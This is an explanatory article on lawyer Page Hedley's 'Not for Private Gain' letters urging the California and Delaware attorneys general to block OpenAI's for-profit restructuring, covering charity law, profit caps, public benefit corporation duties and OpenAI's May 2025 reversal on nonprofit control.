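# Page Hedley's campaign against OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

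## Page Hedley, OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the plan to change it

Page Hedley is a lawyer who advised OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018. In 2025 Hedley was one of the main writers of the "Not for Private Gain" letters, which asked the attorneys general (AGs) of California and Delaware, the state law officers who supervise charities, to stop OpenAI from restructuring. OpenAI started as a charity, and a charity still controlled its business at the time of the first letter. The plan Hedley opposed would have replaced that control with shares.

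After OpenAI, Hedley worked on AI policy at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Hedley had recently left Longview when the first letter came out in April 2025, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The newsletter also lists two other principal authors, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Hedley's contributor page on the legal-affairs site Lawfare gives their post after Longview as senior adviser at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions.

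Hedley left OpenAI before it announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, although the legal entity dates from September 2018, as OpenAI (2025) told a federal court. The campaign came some seven years after their departure. In *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*, an interview by Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025), Hedley recalled being at OpenAI while it worked out the move from a plain nonprofit to a hybrid, and discussing there what temptations success would bring. They said they could only speculate about the later discussions. Their memory is therefore evidence of what the 2019 safeguards were for, but not of why the board wanted to change them in 2024.

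"Ultimately, I'm worried about who owns and controls this technology once it's created," Hedley told the Associated Press in an interview that Newsday carried. Hedley added that OpenAI was increasingly cutting corners on safety testing to release products before competitors, and that almost no one would have the authority to stop it under the new structure.

### The charity and its Charter

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in San Francisco. This charity is at the centre of the dispute and has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The founders were worried about Google, whose subsidiary DeepMind was then the only major company explicitly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that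 outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders did not want a company that answers to shareholders to own such a powerful technology.

OpenAI's founding certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the charity's property to its purposes and barred any private person from profiting from its income or assets. California nonprofits later quoted that clause against OpenAI in their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The purposes at first covered funding AI research and technology for the public's benefit. The wording that OpenAI and its critics now quote as the mission, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", appears in OpenAI's 2018 Charter and its 2020 amended articles of incorporation.

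OpenAI's Charter sets out the principles by which it pursues its mission. In one clause, unusual for any organisation in a race, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This commitment makes sense only if building AGI is a means to something else, and OpenAI also states in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it.

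Not for Private Gain (2025) puts donations to the nonprofit at $130.5 million. OpenAI (2024) gives a slightly higher figure of $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. It says the nonprofit also received computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. By 2019, OpenAI thought it would need to raise about $10 billion to build AGI, roughly seventy times what donors had given in cash.

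### The capped-profit company

OpenAI responded by creating a company that could take investors' money but would be under the charity's control. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company and named it OpenAI LP. It later took the form of limited liability companies, and Hedley calls it the LLC.

The nonprofit's board controlled the LLC. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that the LLC's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. A big purple box at the start of the paperwork stated this. Only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes in the company at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, would get rights to the technology OpenAI made before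 AGI, but the nonprofit would govern AGI itself.

The profit cap limited what investors could earn. For the first round of investors OpenAI set it at 100 times the sum invested. Suppose one of them put in $10 million. The most they could ever receive was

100 × $10 million = $1 billion.

If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. If the share came to $400 million, a fortyfold return, the investor would keep all of it because it would be below the cap.

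OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The round raised over $100 million, so its investors could together collect more than $10 billion before the nonprofit received any excess from them. TechCrunch wrote in 2019 that one could see why some people thought the structure "limited" in name only. People often quote the 100-fold figure as OpenAI's only cap, but it applied to that round alone. Microsoft was not in that round, and OpenAI said that later investors would have different caps, as Fortune (2019) reported. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* describes the later caps as negotiated with each investor, and quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". With a cap of nine times, for example, a $10 million investment would return at most $90 million.

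Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the final caps, so outsiders cannot work out exactly what the nonprofit stood to receive. But it would clearly have received very little if OpenAI were only an ordinary success. The California petitioners estimated that, after Microsoft's later $10 billion investment and the claims of other investors, the nonprofit would receive no profits for years, and then no more than 2 per cent of them for the foreseeable future. Its claim was valuable because AGI might make more money than any company ever has, in which case everything above the caps would go to the public.

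Responding to people who thought the cap meaningless, Hedley told Frazier and colleagues that investors' unhappiness with it should count as some evidence that it limited something.

### Whom directors serve, and who can sue them

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interests. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its purpose and the people it exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are the public. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case that Not for Private Gain relied on, the court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

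Shareholders can enforce such a duty themselves, since they have money at stake and the right to sue on the company's behalf. The public as a whole can't practically go to court, so the law gives the job to a public officer. Delaware law makes its attorney general (AG) responsible for protecting a charity's beneficiaries, and a California statute gives its own AG primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts there. OpenAI had to deal with both, Kathleen Jennings of Delaware because it is incorporated there and Rob Bonta of California because it operates from San Francisco. An AG can take an ordinary company to court for breaking the law, but has no comparable role in making sure its directors serve the right people.

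A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Only shareholders can sue if the directors balance them badly. Hedley said that no PBC had ever had to answer in court for how it balanced the two, and wondered how often shareholders would sue a company for favouring them too much.

Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University who took part in the same interview, thought this relied too heavily on the default rules. He pointed out that founders and investors in private start-ups routinely write their own arrangements, which can give a PBC's shareholders far more say over its directors than the statute does. The shareholders' power therefore depends largely on these contracts, more than on the company's status as a PBC, and OpenAI had not published any.

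The law does not forbid a charity from changing form. Weiss and Hedley agreed that the test is whether the change serves the charitable purpose. Hedley gave the example of a nonprofit whose goal is to make excellent smartphones at low prices. If its founders discovered a huge market for the phones, he said, they ought to switch to a company, because a company would do the job better. Weiss and Hedley had hospitals in mind as the precedent for real conversions of this kind.

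### The December 2024 plan

News that OpenAI might restructure became public around the autumn of 2024, and the company published an outline of its plan on 27 December. The LLC would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and OpenAI's mission would be its stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the LLC for shares in the PBC, at a value that independent financial advisers would determine. It would also hire a leadership team and staff to pursue charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science".

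OpenAI objected to Musk's repeated use of the word "conversion". It told the court that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be one of the best-resourced in history. Both statements were true of the plan, but neither addressed control. Under the plan, the nonprofit would go from managing the whole enterprise to holding shares in it and running a grants programme.

OpenAI did not mention the profit caps in the outline, though Fortune (2024) expected any limit on investors' returns to change along with the structure. It also gave no figure for the nonprofit's shares. Press reports in January 2025 suggested about $30 billion, which Not for Private Gain later calculated to be between 9 and 19 per cent of the company, depending on which of two valuations was used.

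The main reason OpenAI gave was money. Training GPT-4, which it released in 2023, took 67 times as much computing power as GPT-3 and nearly 1.2 million times as much as GPT-1, and rivals such as Google, Amazon and Meta were spending billions. Investors wanted to back OpenAI, the company wrote, but at this scale they needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI could offer employees only an unfamiliar interest in capped profits, while its main competitors could all offer ordinary shares. Weiss explained that because most start-ups fail, their investors depend on enormous returns from the few that succeed, and a cap limits those returns.

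OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission" and made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the company. In its April 2025 court filing, OpenAI warned that halting the restructuring would harm the mission and benefit competitors that did not share it.

In that filing, OpenAI disclosed that investors in its most recent funding rounds had insisted on terms that would release them from certain funding commitments, or let them redeem their money with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. According to Obsolete, which drew partly on reporting in the *Wall Street Journal*, $20 billion of a $40 billion round depended on a restructuring by the end of 2025, and investors who had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back with 10 per cent interest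 if OpenAI had not converted within two years.

These terms are good evidence that investors wanted the change, but weaker evidence that the mission required it, because OpenAI had itself agreed to the deadlines and could then cite them as a reason to hurry. The fundraising record can be read either way. OpenAI had raised over $46 billion since October 2024 under the old structure, but from investors who expected that structure to change.

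### Other opponents

The outline drew immediate criticism. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in it and worried that a rich nonprofit on the side would give the PBC leeway to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, was by far the best-known opponent. He sued in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a broader one in federal court that August, with claims including fraud, breach of charitable trust and racketeering. He argued that he had donated about $44 million on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, and he wanted the court to block the restructuring. The judge refused an emergency order in March 2025. By then, Musk and a group of investors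 had offered $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but the board rejected the bid and OpenAI called it a sham. Shortly before the 2026 trial, he also asked for Altman's removal as chief executive, according to Perlman's *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'* (2026). He testified that he had nothing against for-profit AI companies as such but objected to turning a nonprofit into one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

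Musk was an awkward advocate for the public because he had his own company. Bonta's office turned down Musk's request to sue in California's name and mentioned his apparent personal and financial interest in OpenAI's assets.

A coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and labour groups petitioned Bonta on 9 April 2025 to halt the restructuring while he investigated, establish the full value of the charity's assets, and move those assets to one or more independent nonprofits. The coalition's model was from the 1990s, when California regulators made nonprofit health providers that became companies fund new foundations at a full and fair price. So the coalition could in principle have accepted a separation of charity and business, provided the charity got everything it was owed and OpenAI's directors no longer ran it.

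Two days later, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, filed a brief in support of Musk's case. They argued that the nonprofit's authority over the company was fundamental to the mission, and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people who believed they would be working for humanity rather than shareholders. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that the Charter had served as "a smokescreen" to attract and keep idealistic staff.

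Hedley's letter reached the two attorneys general (AGs) within the same month. Hedley told the Associated Press that some signatories supported Musk's lawsuit, while others were "understandably cynical" about a plaintiff who had his own AI company. The group asked the AGs to act independently of that case. Unlike the California coalition, it held that no price could make up for the loss of control.

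## The April 2025 letter and its case against selling control

Hedley, Gandhi and Whitmer were the letter's main authors. The group sent it to Bonta and Jennings on 17 April 2025 and published it on 23 April. Goldman reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025) that the group also gave a copy to the nonprofit's board. Thirty-five people and two organisations signed the letter. Ten signatories, including Hedley, had worked at OpenAI, and five of those ten had also joined the former employees' brief in Musk's case that month. Three signatories were Nobel laureates: the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the physics prize in 2024 for his work on deep learning. Most of the others were professors of law, business or computer science, or worked for advocacy groups.

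An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the nonprofit would be stronger after the change, and that other AI labs were PBCs too, including Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The group answered that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed worked at Anthropic. OpenAI's statement did not address who would control the company.

### Why no price would do

The argument begins with the wording of OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. That does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself. Greg Brockman, its president, said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Almost anything that brought in money would serve a mission to build AGI, but money helps AGI go well only some of the time, and a race to build it first could do harm. Hedley told Frazier and colleagues that people had not paid enough attention to the difference between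 building AGI and making sure it goes well.

The group filled the letter with old remarks by Altman and Brockman, which could serve as legal evidence as well as rhetoric. Delaware courts follow the plain meaning of an organisation's articles and consider outside evidence only if the wording is ambiguous, while California courts consider it if the wording could reasonably have the meaning that the evidence supports. The group thought the plain wording was enough, but the quotations would help if a court found it unclear.

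The group next relied on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Supreme Court of Delaware case about what a charity's directors may do. A family foundation had about 80 per cent of its assets in shares of one company, Alleghany. Tax law required the foundation to sell most of them by 1986 or pay a penalty, so its directors swapped the shares for American Express stock that Alleghany owned. All four directors held large blocks of Alleghany shares, and Delaware's attorney general challenged the deal.

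The court held that any action posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is ultra vires, or beyond the organisation's legal powers. Hedley's group argued that giving up control of OpenAI would be such an action. The outcome helps them less, because the AG lost. The court found the swap fair and warned that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions if they are valid on their face.

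But part of the court's reasoning does help them. In considering whether the foundation's members should have voted on the swap, the court noted that the foundation was in the "business" of holding investments and giving away the profits, so trading one portfolio for another of similar value did not change its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, holds its company in order to decide what the company does, and shares of equal value would not let it do that.

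Most of the public debate had been about price. Tax law requires a charity's assets to stay in the charitable sector, so a business that takes them over must generally pay fair market value, as Fortune (2024) explained. Hedley called price "the wrong question" and compared the plan to a nonprofit that exists to protect a particular patch of rainforest selling it to a lumber company, in which case the forest would be lost even if the company paid a fair price.

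Hedley accepted hospital conversions as the relevant precedent, without going into the details of any case, and the comparison seems to help the letter's argument. A hospital can treat patients whether it is nonprofit or for-profit, and a foundation funded by the sale can pay for the care of people who can't afford it. It is much harder to say what OpenAI's nonprofit could buy to replace control. Not for Private Gain conceded that money could in principle buy influence over AGI, but argued that nobody could now buy as much as the nonprofit already had.

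The group found some support for this in a 2002 Pennsylvania case. The state's attorney general had sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods, and the court found that even a control premium, the extra amount buyers pay for controlling shares, would be inadequate. The ruling doesn't bind courts in Delaware or California, but it shows at least one court has taken the idea seriously.

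It was also unclear whether the nonprofit would receive any premium for giving up control. It would get shares in the PBC in exchange for its claim on profits, but OpenAI did not put a value on the nonprofit's right to run the company.

OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would use its wealth for health care, education and science. The group asked the AGs to imagine a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good causes. The analogy shows the mismatch between what the nonprofit would give up and what it would do afterwards. But it overstates OpenAI's position, because the United States had only one Manhattan Project and OpenAI has several strong American competitors.

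### The six safeguards

The group compared the 2019 structure with the December 2024 plan on six points. Altman had described versions of the first five to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 as reasons OpenAI would stay focused on its mission. The sixth comes from the Charter.

| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan, in the group's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | Yes | No |
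| Leaders owe the mission a fiduciary duty that the AGs can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits are capped and the nonprofit gets the rest | Yes | Rumoured no |
| Most board members are independent | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown |

Only the first two answers follow directly from the move to a PBC. The group inferred the loss of the profit caps from press reports that recent investments depended on removing them. Reports conflicted on whether Altman would receive shares, and he denied a rumour that he would get 7 per cent.

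The group presumed that the PBC and its investors would own AGI, since OpenAI had announced no other arrangement. It also cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Microsoft had discussed dropping the term that denied Microsoft access to AGI. As for the stop-and-assist promise, Altman himself had said that the existing structure was what allowed OpenAI to stop competing and help someone else. The group argued that a PBC could repeat the promise and later abandon it for reasons unrelated to the mission.

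Brockman said in 2019 that OpenAI needed to write its own rules rather than simply become a PBC. He listed a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. Five years later, OpenAI proposed a PBC without committing to any of the three.

### What the group asked for

The letter lists thirteen questions for the attorneys general to investigate. One was what had changed between May 2023, when Altman praised the safeguards to Congress, and September 2024. Another was whether the board had formally approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring, and what the directors knew at the time.

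The group also wanted to know which directors had taken part in the decision and whether any of them would receive shares. The answers could determine who bears the burden of proof in a Delaware court. Under *Oberly*, directors with a personal interest in a deal must prove that it is entirely fair. If disinterested directors approve it, the burden falls on the AG, although the Supreme Court of Delaware added that even their approval is not binding when a deal clearly threatens the charity's purpose.

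Not for Private Gain mainly asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and preserve the safeguards. It called for the duty to the mission to be enforceable by the attorneys general, directors and others with a special interest in the matter.

The group thought stopping the plan would not be enough, because the safeguards had not kept management from trying to remove them. It asked for a board on which most members had no personal interest in the company, with enough expertise, staff and money to oversee a business that had thousands of employees and that investors valued at $300 billion. Management would have to regularly update the board on anything that might conflict with the mission, and the attorneys general or an independent body would supervise the changes.

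The group also asked for the removal of any director who had "undermined the integrity of the board's decision", but did not accuse anyone by name. *Oberly* gives this request some support, since the court wrote that Delaware judges have the power and the duty to remove a faithless director of a charity. But the court set a demanding standard for removal. It let the foundation's president stay even though he had violated its certificate by leaving required places among its members empty for eleven years. He had filled the places by then, and no one had shown that the foundation suffered.

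### Hedley's case that OpenAI had drifted

In an Associated Press interview carried by Newsday, Hedley complained about safety testing and predicted that cutting corners would do more damage as AI grew more capable, and that the new structure would add to the pressure to rush. Hedley gave Frazier and colleagues an example of what a board should do. If investors want a model out next week and staff have not finished testing whether it could help someone make a bioweapon, directors with a legal duty to the public can make the company wait two more months.

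Hedley had left OpenAI years before the conduct they were criticising, so they were judging it from outside. The six charges in the letter belong to the whole group, and all of them rest at least partly on press reports:

- The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's testing had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources.
- *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a launch date.
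- *Fortune* reported that OpenAI never delivered the 20 per cent of its computing power that it had promised to a team working on the safety of AGI.
- *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to water down its AI rules, while Altman was calling for regulation in public.
- *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars for chips and AI. The group contrasted this with his earlier statement that it might soon be important to limit the world's computing resources. It also wrote that he was dealing with "U.S. adversaries".
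- *Vox* reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees into very restrictive agreements not to criticise it.

All of this happened while the nonprofit was in charge, which complicates the argument for keeping it in charge. The group responded in a footnote that if OpenAI breaks an enforceable commitment, the remedy is to enforce it.

Gad Weiss, who was interviewed with Hedley, made the difficulty harder to answer by arguing that Altman and the investors will have a good deal of control over OpenAI whatever its documents say. He drew this conclusion from November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman and then backed down after employees and outside partners revolted. If he is right, the nonprofit had less control to sell than the group supposed. Hedley did not respond to this directly. The group's best answer is probably its list of board reforms, together with an attorney general's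 power to go to court even when a board backs down.

### Capital, rivals and a richer charity

Weiss also argued, as OpenAI did, that the restructuring would attract money and talent on better terms by making the company's structure more ordinary. He said the public could benefit as well as investors if this made OpenAI a stronger competitor. He added that being careful about safety is often good business.

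Hedley agreed that the interests of investors and the public overlap a great deal. Under the existing structure, OpenAI could already raise money, sell products and consider its investors. It could not put investors first where their interests conflicted with the public's, and Hedley thought the restructuring would change only that. "If their interests were entirely aligned," Hedley said, OpenAI's founders had made a mistake in choosing a nonprofit.

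This is a good reply on the legal duties, but Hedley was less convincing about money. Hedley asked why investors would want the restructuring if it left the nonprofit better off, but a simpler structure could make the whole company more valuable, so investors and the nonprofit could both gain.

Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago who signed the letter, wrote in a statement published by Obsolete that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits what a company can raise. But that cap applied only to the first round, and later investors faced much lower ones. The group argued more convincingly that OpenAI had treated two separate changes as one. Investors had asked for a simpler capital structure, but OpenAI had not explained why it could not simplify or lift the caps while leaving the nonprofit in control.

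The argument from competition reflects a fear that someone worse will build AGI first. Not for Private Gain replied that this assumes OpenAI is the better choice, which the six charges were meant to dispute. OpenAI's legal duty to the public was what most distinguished it from its competitors, and the plan would remove that duty.

OpenAI had also warned the US government about China. The group answered that OpenAI was not the only American company at the frontier. If the aim was for an American company to build AGI first, a nonprofit could lend its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government. This fits the spirit of the Charter, but investors who had just put in billions of dollars would be very unlikely to agree to it. The group added that the profit motive could work against American interests, citing the chipmaker Nvidia, which was lobbying to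 sell more of its technology in China.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and one of Hedley's interviewers, thought that Google seemed to be in the best position, and that OpenAI's structure mattered much less if it was not going to build AGI first. Hedley replied that OpenAI was still at or near the front, and that its leaders' decade of public commitments ought to count for something. But Hedley gave most weight to OpenAI's influence on other AI companies. These companies faced little regulation, so when one of them published its testing plans or let a government examine a model early, the others came under pressure to do the same. OpenAI's founders had meant it to lead in this way, and Hedley thought it no longer did.

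Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes *Obsolete*, was sympathetic to the letter but thought some price could be enough. Lovely had once consulted for Longview and was then in residence at a funder of Encode, and disclosed both ties. Lovely pointed out that OpenAI is only one company, and that others can overtake it if it slows down for safety. A truly independent charity with $150 billion, set up to lobby for binding safeguards on every developer, might therefore do more for the mission than control of OpenAI. Rozenshtein put a similar argument to Hedley, using a figure of a trillion dollars.

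Hedley told Rozenshtein that donors in 2015 could have bought stakes in AI companies if they had wanted a share of AI's profits to spend on charity, but that was not why they gave. He also said that an outside foundation, however rich, could not order a company to delay a release. Both points are reasonable, but Lovely's imagined charity would not need that power if it could get governments to order every company to delay. The group's claim that no sum could ever be enough is therefore too strong. The group also did not need to claim so much, because OpenAI had offered nothing like Lovely's charity.

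## What nonprofit control meant after OpenAI's reversal in May 2025

On 5 May 2025, eighteen days after Hedley's group sent its letter, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2025) announced in a blog post that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. The company kept most of its December plan, including the move to a PBC in which the nonprofit would hold shares.

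OpenAI also confirmed that it would remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is an odd reason to remove high caps, because they cost investors little if competition keeps any one company from making extraordinary profits, and otherwise they do what OpenAI designed them to do. The argument works better for the later, lower caps, which could limit investors' returns even if OpenAI fell well short of AGI.

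Fortune (2025) described OpenAI as "reversing course". Hedley discussed the news on 8 May in POLITICO Tech's *OpenAI reversed its restructuring plans. Critics aren't cheering* (2025). Transformer's *Who will 'control' OpenAI?* quoted Hedley as saying that, from what OpenAI had made public, "this does not seem at all like a victory". Later that month, Hedley told Frazier and colleagues that the headlines had "wildly mischaracterized" the change. Hedley thought the only new element was that the nonprofit would have some kind of controlling vote.

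OpenAI had not explained what it meant by control. The day after the announcement, Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's nonprofit law programme, noted in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* that OpenAI called the nonprofit a "large" shareholder and seemed to avoid saying "largest" or "majority". Special voting rights could still give the nonprofit control with a smaller stake, but press reports disagreed on whether it could remove the PBC's directors. Jennings said she would review whether the nonprofit "retains appropriate control", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

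### The follow-up letter of 12 May

Hedley wrote to the AGs again on 12 May, with Whitmer, Vivian Dong of Whitmer's organisation, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on PBCs. Because OpenAI had published few details, Not For Private Gain (2025) examined what Delaware law would produce by default, without assuming any terms that OpenAI had not promised. The group focused on whether OpenAI would still have a duty to put its mission first, and whether the AGs could still enforce that duty.

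Under the LLC, two arrangements together created that duty. The operating agreement put the mission and the Charter ahead of profit, and the nonprofit managed the company through a wholly owned intermediary, OpenAI GP LLC. Hedley explained to Frazier and colleagues that OpenAI needed both because the AGs could not have enforced the operating agreement by itself, but they had authority over the nonprofit, which ran the company.

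A default PBC would have neither arrangement. Its directors would only have to balance the mission against other interests. A controlling shareholder elects the directors, can sometimes remove them, and votes on fundamental transactions they propose, but it does not manage the company. The group quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's statement in *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff* (2005) that shareholders' control is "often latent and indirect in form".

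Even if the nonprofit held a controlling vote, the directors it elected would have the same duty to balance interests as directors elected by investors. The group argued that if the nonprofit fired directors for choosing profit over the mission, their replacements would face the same circumstances and might have to make the same choice.

The AGs' authority would shrink along with the nonprofit's. They can sue a charity's directors for failing to use their powers, but they can't make the directors use powers the charity no longer has.

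### A risky release under each structure

Take Hedley's example of a profitable model that investors want out next week, although staff need two more months for bioweapon tests.

Under the LLC structure, the nonprofit manages the company, so the nonprofit's board can order it to delay the release. The board can consider the harm the delay would do, including the loss of research that the forgone money would have paid for, but it can't put investors' returns ahead of the mission. Investors have little reason to complain, because they accepted these priorities when they invested. If the board allows the release to benefit investors, an attorney general can sue the board's members for breaching their duty to the public.

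In a default PBC, the company's own directors decide. They must weigh shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the mission, and they could lawfully conclude that two months is too long. As a shareholder, the nonprofit would have no vote on the release. It could perhaps replace the directors, but not give them orders. Only shareholders could sue the directors for balancing these interests badly. An AG could ask a court only whether the nonprofit's board had properly used whatever rights it held.

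The difference is somewhat smaller than the group suggested. As a large shareholder, the nonprofit could presumably bring such a suit itself, and an AG could press it to do so. The weakness of the balancing duty also matters less if the nonprofit can hire and fire the PBC's directors. It could choose cautious people, and courts that leave directors so much freedom in balancing are unlikely to force them to release a model they think is unsafe. But the law wouldn't require the directors to hold the model back, so if the nonprofit's board lost interest in safety, an AG would have a much weaker case than under the LLC.

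### What the group wanted instead

Not For Private Gain asked the AGs to insist on one change to the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that sets out a company's powers and purposes. The certificate would state that officers and directors owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of every other interest, including those of shareholders. Delaware law lets a certificate define directors' powers this way, so OpenAI could have a PBC with ordinary shares and still put its mission first.

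The group then offered two ways to make this duty enforceable, and asked the AGs to require either one:

- OpenAI could give the nonprofit at least the powers it had under the LLC's operating agreement. These should include the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives, with protection against later amendments or new shares that would weaken the nonprofit's position.
- The certificate could set up some other system of enforcement, at least as independent and robust as supervision by the AGs. The group did not say who would run it.

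The operating agreement was not public, so the group could not fully list the powers it was asking for. The attorneys general would have to obtain the document and check.

The group was more conciliatory than in April, when it had asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring. It called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction" and praised the nonprofit's board for listening to outsiders. It set aside the profit caps and the nonprofit's claim to AGI, although it thought giving them up could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors. This fit its earlier argument that control mattered more than money. Hedley sounded more suspicious on the Lawfare podcast, where he offered the "cynical, best guess" that OpenAI had repackaged an idea it was already considering as a big concession.

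### OpenAI's letter to California

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which its lawyers sent to Bonta on 15 May, defines control much more precisely than the announcement had. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for significant decisions, including any change to the mission and any sale of the company. The letter replied to the California coalition's petition of 9 April, so it does not address the arguments of Hedley's group.

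These terms gave the nonprofit many of the powers the group had asked for. If the directors in the bioweapon example insisted on releasing the model, the nonprofit could dismiss them. But the lawyers did not mention model releases among the decisions that needed the nonprofit's consent, and they acknowledged that the PBC's directors "must balance three interests" under Delaware law. They did not offer to give the directors a primary duty to the mission, the one change the group had wanted in every case.

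OpenAI presented this as a fair compromise. The PBC would be accountable to investors and have a capital structure they recognised, while the nonprofit would keep the company committed to its mission. The lawyers added to OpenAI's earlier arguments about capital and rivals, saying that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the existing structure.

They also argued that the coalition's demand for a full valuation of the nonprofit's assets no longer applied, because OpenAI was not selling control. They cited Mozilla as a precedent, since it is a nonprofit that controls the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla shows that a charity can run a business this way, but its foundation owns the whole company, so the directors don't have to balance outside shareholders' returns against the mission.

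The lawyers were less fair to the coalition when they said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. The coalition had made that claim almost four weeks before the reversal, when OpenAI's published plan was for the PBC to run the business.

### Power that the documents do not give

Weiss's argument that investors and Altman will have power whatever the documents say also applies to the new plan. He called Altman "essentially inseparable" from OpenAI, but saw two possible interpretations of the failed attempt to fire him in November 2023. OpenAI may have meant the nonprofit to have complete control, in which case the structure failed. Or it may always have known that investors and Altman would be powerful, and given the nonprofit all the formal control as a counterweight. In that case, giving some of that control to a PBC's board would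 make investors and Altman even more powerful.

Weiss also doubted that investors wanted OpenAI to abandon its mission. He added that recent changes to Delaware law had made it easier for shareholders to take over decisions that belong to the board by default.

On the defaults, Hedley replied that OpenAI could put the mission first in the PBC's certificate but had not said it would. Hedley would assume it wouldn't until it made that commitment. On investors' intentions, Hedley replied that the mission would not be theirs to begin with, since they would own shares in a company with different goals and have no responsibility to the charity's purpose.

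Hedley came closest to answering the point about informal power earlier in the interview, by describing the 2019 safeguards as OpenAI's effort "to tie itself to the mast". When Hedley was at OpenAI, people there expected investors and employees with a financial interest to gain enormous influence as AGI came closer. Hedley agreed with Weiss that the pressure was real, and took it as a reason for protections that nobody could remove.

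OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit had come out of November 2023 "stronger than ever". It had added five independent directors within months, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. Chan Loui was more concerned about whether the company would give the board full and candid information, a weakness she thought the episode had exposed. The directors would need that information to act on a risky model.

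The reversal is some evidence against Weiss. Altman had promoted the restructuring and investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on it, yet OpenAI changed the plan after talks with two AGs who had special authority over it only because it was a charity. An AG does not need OpenAI's money or the loyalty of its staff, and so can hold out where the board did not in 2023. But this argument holds only if the AGs were the reason for the change.

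### What moved OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI said it made its decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. It did not mention Hedley's letter. In the reply to Bonta ten days later, its lawyers used "civic leaders" to refer to the California nonprofits behind the April petition, so OpenAI may not have meant the phrase to include Hedley's group.

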